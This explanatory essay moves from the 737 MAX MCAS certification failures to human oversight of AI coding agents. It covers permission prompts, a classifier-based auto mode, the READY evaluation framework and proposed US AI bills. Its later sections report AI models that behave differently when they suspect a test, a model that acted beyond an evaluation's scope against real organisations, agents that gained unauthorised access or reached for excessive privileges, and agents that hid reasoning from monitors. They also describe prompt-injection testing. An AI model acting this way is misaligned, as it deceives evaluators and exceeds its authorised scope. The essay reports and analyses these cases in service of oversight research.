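| Class | Possible effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
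| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Demonstrating the lowest rate directly would take about 3 billion failure-free flight hours, by the rule of three. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, much as reactor analysts do.

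The manufacturer considers how pilots will respond when it classifies the severity of a failure. A wrong command may be only a major failure if the crew corrects it at once, but it may destroy the plane if they don't. An optimistic assumption about the crew can therefore lower the reliability that the manufacturer has to demonstrate for the equipment.

### Four seconds

Boeing classed a wrong MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" hazard, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It expected pilots to notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls and reset the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to its motor.

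The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the design allowed pilots four seconds to respond, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of movement. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software could also work at lower speeds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At 0.27 degrees a second, the original version would have stopped after about two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have faced the same movement as one who took four. With the new version, the slower pilot would face more than twice as much movement as the faster one. Boeing had pilots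 reassess the danger in a simulator after the change, but kept it in the same hazard class.

A system whose failure was classified as "major" did not need a backup sensor. The MAX had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

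A hypothetical calculation shows how much safety depended on the crew. If a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, the maximum rate allowed for a major failure, and one crew in 100 then fails to recover, a plane crashes once in 10 million flight hours. That is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. A design with one sensor would meet the catastrophic limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover. If MCAS acted only when two independent sensors agreed, a false activation would require both to be wrong in the same hour, which would happen once in 10 billion flight hours. The plane would then meet the limit even if no crew recovered.

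The joint review also questioned how Boeing calculated the risk of a wrong MCAS command in rarer flight conditions. Boeing classed such a command as hazardous, which required a probability below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. It multiplied the system's failure rate by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance of being in those conditions, so the system itself could fail up to once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers thought the FAA had meant the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for meeting a reliability target.

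### From one sensor to two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight, the sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The plane landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches.

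On 29 October 2018 a new crew took off from Jakarta in the same plane. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the plane was close to stalling. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few commands, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

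The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive on how MAX pilots should recognise the fault and cut power to the motor. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began reading 59 degrees higher than its twin shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, then did so again. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have turned the power back on and briefly corrected the stabiliser electrically. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the plane dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

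Some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. But each captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. A safety assessment also has to cover the pilots who will fly the plane, including those flying after a bad repair or facing confusing warnings.

### What the simulator left out

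Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to a wrong MCAS command, but according to the NTSB, the simulator moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore had no shaking control column and no warnings about speed and altitude. On the real flights, the fault set off several alarms before MCAS first acted, and the crews had no indication of which problem to deal with first.

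The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alarms would affect pilots' responses. The crews of the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The board had seen similar confusion in the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus, whose crew could not work out from a series of failure messages that the plane's speed sensors were blocked.

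The assumption that pilots would respond within a few seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. The joint review found no studies to support it and noted that the three-second reaction time was decades old, citing guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond, but airline pilots on an ordinary flight don't expect one. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

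### What Boeing knew

Boeing had some evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its pilots dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A Boeing engineer asked by email whether the company should classify the failure as catastrophic, on "the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

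The slow response came from one pilot in a demanding manoeuvre, so it is weak evidence of how often airline crews would fail. It was still a good reason to test more pilots.

Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, said he first learnt of the result while preparing for the committee's interview in 2020. When he approved MCAS, he also did not know that it relied on one sensor or could act repeatedly.

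In 2015 and 2016, other Boeing engineers had asked about a faulty sensor. Participants at a June 2016 meeting decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, they reasoned that a false reading would also set off other systems, such as the control-column shaker, and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar piloting techniques. But most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, within hours of approving the more powerful version, Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA eventually agreed.

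### Who checked the assumption

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate similarly to gain expertise they lack, and the joint reviewers did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself. On the MAX, however, the FAA delegated a high share of approvals while knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Some FAA engineers had limited experience of important parts of the plane. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing certification work.

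At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA had prepared, approved or received the documents recording the ten-second response. Boeing also did not update parts of the certification paperwork when it made MCAS more powerful. The FAA received information about MCAS in pieces, through different groups, and Boeing presented the software as a small addition to an existing system.

The safety calculation relied on an assumed pilot reaction that nobody had measured under realistic conditions, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing, whose design depended on that assumption. Both Boeing and an unfinished FAA review after the first crash concluded that the certification had broken no rules. A more accurate sensor failure rate would not have corrected the mistake, because the hazard class was wrong before anyone calculated whether the equipment met the limit for that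 class.

### A second estimate

The FAA made another estimate in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash. It assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a wrong MCAS command. Even so, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 planes, or about one every two years, unless Boeing changed the software. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying.

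A rough calculation shows why this might have seemed acceptable. If each of the 4,800 planes flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 10,000 plane-years. At that rate, a fleet of 350 would have about a 2% chance of a crash in the seven months before the fix. But two crews were known to have faced the fault by then, and one had crashed. If half of all crews failed instead of 1%, the expected number of crashes over the same period would be about one.

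Two flights were good reason to doubt a failure rate of 1%, though far too few to establish one of 50%. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash.

### Reforms

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. These changes reduce the harm a slow response can cause, so the plane's safety depends less on pilots responding within the disputed four seconds.

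In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It bars the FAA from delegating the review of a safety assessment until the agency has itself checked the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. It also required airliners certified from the end of 2022 onward to have a modern crew-alerting system. Congress later exempted the two MAX models still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add another check on the angle-of-attack sensors and a way to silence false stall warnings.

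The FAA amended its system safety rules in August 2024 (FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024)) and replaced guidance dating from 1988. As the 2020 law required, the new guidance emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. Documentation makes an assumption easier to challenge but does not show that it is correct. The joint review had gone further, asking manufacturers to validate response times for each failure in realistic conditions, with all the accompanying alarms. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and then require their use.

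In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah propose that manufacturers compare the time an operator needs to respond to each hazard with the time available across a range of scenarios. A design would pass only if the operator was too late in fewer than 0.1% of them, which would turn the assumed response into a performance requirement. They suggest estimating this figure by computer simulation, with a language model helping to turn manuals into procedures. The simulation would need checking against real crews, and confirming the 0.1% figure directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even with a crew that reliable, the hypothetical one-sensor plane's risk would be ten times the limit for catastrophic failures, so it would still need the second sensor.

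### Certifying machine learning

Failure rates per flight hour work well for a sensor that wears out or breaks. They are harder to apply to software, which may do what its designers specified and still be dangerous, as MCAS was. Regulators therefore also ask for evidence of how a company developed and checked the software. Machine learning complicates this because engineers cannot trace each of a model's responses to a rule somebody wrote.

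The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. The agency asks for evidence about the training data, the conditions in which the model is meant to work and how people use its output.

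The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also favours a gradual approach, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. It distinguishes models that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. A fixed model is easier to certify because the version in service is the one the developer tested.

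## AI agents that ask a person for permission

Aviation regulators plan to start with machine learning that assists a trained crew in a narrow job. Software developers already use AI agents with much broader powers. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a long task by choosing its own steps. If a developer asks one to fix a fault in a website, it might read the code, edit a file, run a test, and try again if the test fails. Most steps are harmless, but a single command could delete a database or publish a company's passwords.

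The usual safeguard is a permission prompt. Before a step that might be risky, the agent shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

### What the approvals filter out

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, and this figure, like any override rate, does not show whether users reject the unsafe ones.

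Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the formula for the residual error rate, m would be about 86% on average and 95% late in a session.

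Anthropic also tested the same commands on "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier checks each step and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The published totals imply these results:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

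Auto mode caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have rejected about 16. Adding the testers' reviews to auto mode would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a practice environment, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. The published results also omit how often the testers and the classifier rejected safe commands, so they give m but not o. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

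Data from real work suggest the same thing but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on what the software flags. If it flagged more trivial events in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if that mode were no safer.

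### Experienced users approve less often

Many users stop answering permission prompts. New users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on a February 2026 Anthropic study. Among people who have used the tool for 750 sessions or more, the share is more than 40%, according to a summary of the study by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

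These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. That may be a sensible use of their attention, because someone who knows where the agent tends to go wrong can watch for those moments. But the interruption rate does not show whether people step in at the right time. Watching is also harder when the agent works longer. The typical stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

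Users can also weaken the prompts through their settings. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A company could therefore require human approval in its written policy while many of its developers worked without it.

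### Reviewing fewer steps

People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read and disagree when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

But a plan can't list every later step. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the step. A person who had approved the original plan might never have known about the attempt.

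Selective review therefore needs a reliable way to pick out the few consequential steps. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 steps are dangerous, and a sorting program sends a reviewer 90 of them along with 1% of the safe steps, about 1,090 in all. About one in 12 of the steps the reviewer sees is then dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, which gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert. If the reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous steps they see, the program and reviewer together stop 72 of the 100. A reviewer who saw every step but caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would stop about 14.

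Reviewers also need enough information to judge a step. Uploading code may be routine if the destination is private but a serious leak if it is public. Anthropic gives its classifier information about whether the destination is private and about any unsaved work that a command might erase. A person who sees only the text of the command may not know either of these things.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may be good advice if people pay more attention when the stakes are obvious, but the experiment did not test whether they do. An employer could test this by occasionally planting an unsafe change in a practice copy of its own system.

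### Testing the agent and its reviewer together

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate an agent together with the people who check its work. The framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), comes mainly from Scale AI. It starts from a particular job and an oversight policy, which specifies when the agent can proceed alone and when a person must review, correct or take over the work.

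READY has two main measures. Reliability, R(π), is the expected share of cases that end successfully under policy π. If success means only a correct result, 1 − R(π) is the residual error rate, but an organisation can also require that the agent consulted the right evidence or followed company rules. Cost, C(π), covers both running the agent and paying reviewers. Given a required reliability Y, the aim is to find the policy that

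minimises C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y

The evaluation has three stages:

1. The agent works through a representative set of cases, and evaluators score the results.
2. The researchers use some of the evidence to choose the cheapest policy that appears to meet the target.
3. They freeze that policy and test it on cases they did not use to choose it.

The last stage matters because, when researchers compare many policies on the same cases, the highest score may be partly due to luck. The results on the new cases must also be strong enough to show statistically that the system meets the target. With 400 new cases, for example, a system would have to succeed in nearly 80% of them to show with 95% confidence that its true success rate was above 76%.

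Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to clinical audits, using 750 cases and 16 AI systems. In one audit, the agent had to decide from a patient's records whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the patient's normal kidney readings, check the time of the scan, apply a medical standard and cite its evidence. It then answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gave a confidence level. The oversight policy determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

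| | Correct without review | Share needing human review to qualify at 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, but a hospital using GPT-5.4 would have to review 96 more cases in every 1,000. A test of accuracy alone would not show this difference. An agent needs less review if its mistakes are easy to pick out, for instance because it expresses low confidence when it is wrong.

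The result depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and READY takes a model of the human reviewer as an input. Suppose an agent gets 275 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the policy sends 300 cases to a clinician, including 150 of the wrong ones. A clinician who made no mistakes would raise the system's accuracy to 87.5%. One who missed 60% of the errors in those 300 cases and changed 5% of the correct answers to wrong ones would raise it to only about 78%. An organisation that assumed perfect review could therefore choose a policy that fails in practice, so it would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy first.

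A target of 76% also allows nearly a quarter of the audits to be wrong. READY lets an organisation choose a stricter target and add a limit on the severity of failures, which would be essential for an agent that could destroy data. Permission prompts also make policies harder to compare. When review happens only at the end, researchers can compare policies by replaying saved results. If a person rejects a step halfway through, the agent then acts differently, so researchers have to run or simulate each policy separately.

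### When a model recognises a test

READY assumes that an agent behaves in the test as it will in use. That assumption is less secure with recent models, which often recognise that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

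In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema distinguishes between a model considering that it might be in a test and behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

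Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one in 1,000 tasks when it believes the task is real, but in one in 10,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, evaluators will observe about one harmful action per 7,400 trials. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be more than seven times higher. Running more trials would make the evaluators' estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

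Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. Some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and measurements on ordinary roads exposed the cheating. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, and measuring its behaviour in ordinary use may be a similar remedy.

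Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope of an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people, so mistaking the targets for simulated people cannot fully explain its behaviour. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

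### Evidence from real use

One way to address agents' ability to recognise tests is to monitor them while they do real work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. But it warns that many of the methods are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that some of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

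Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed by California, New York and Illinois that cover incident reporting for the most advanced AI models. But the number of reported incidents depends on how thoroughly a company searches for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search missed some relevant records, and Anthropic found a fourth case while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

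Those records came from internal testing and training, not from customers. To estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, a regulator would also need to know how many sessions or actions took place, as NHTSA would need mileage to turn Tesla's crash reports into a rate. The regulator would need separate figures for each permission setting, because an agent that requires manual approval and one with all checks switched off are different systems.

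Developers can also release an agent in stages, as Utah plans to do with AI prescriptions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team customers in August 2026, but initially left it optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review it. The announcement did not include an error rate that would stop the rollout. Rare harms are easy to miss in small early stages, so each stage needs a limit on the damage an agent can do and a rule for moving to the next.

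### Three bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who evaluates the model | Main requirement or power | Status |
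|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models would have to meet government standards before internal or external use | Discussion draft |

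Evaluating a model before release makes sense for some dangers. If a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, the regulator needs to know before millions of people can use it. Testing before internal use also matters, because developers' staff use models that have not been released to the public. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to require independent evaluations at both stages.

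The same model can be part of different systems. One company may give an agent access only to a practice copy of its software, with a classifier checking each command. Another may connect the same model to its live customer database and switch off the permission prompts. A regulator could test the model thoroughly and still know little about the risk at either company.

Model tests can also leave out safeguards that customers would have. AISI's July evaluation ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its generally released models. The company Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could make agents harm their users. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the tests left out the safeguards in Anthropic's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement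 of the model, not of every safeguard in a given deployment. The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below about 0.4% if every attempt were independent, but only below about 4% if repeating a scenario added no new information.

Some parts of the proposals cover more than the model itself. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to find out how their agents behave in use. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a supporter of the original FRONTIER Act, wants independent verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. That would bring evaluation closer to performance-based regulation if the verifiers could see data from customers as well as test results.

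The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" as they develop new models. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A ban might be justified if regulators could not estimate the risk, but they would still need to define the level of oversight they required. If they only required a researcher to approve each experiment, a company could comply by using a researcher who approved 97% of requests without reading them. Regulators could instead require the company to plant unsafe proposals among the real ones and report how many its reviewers stopped.
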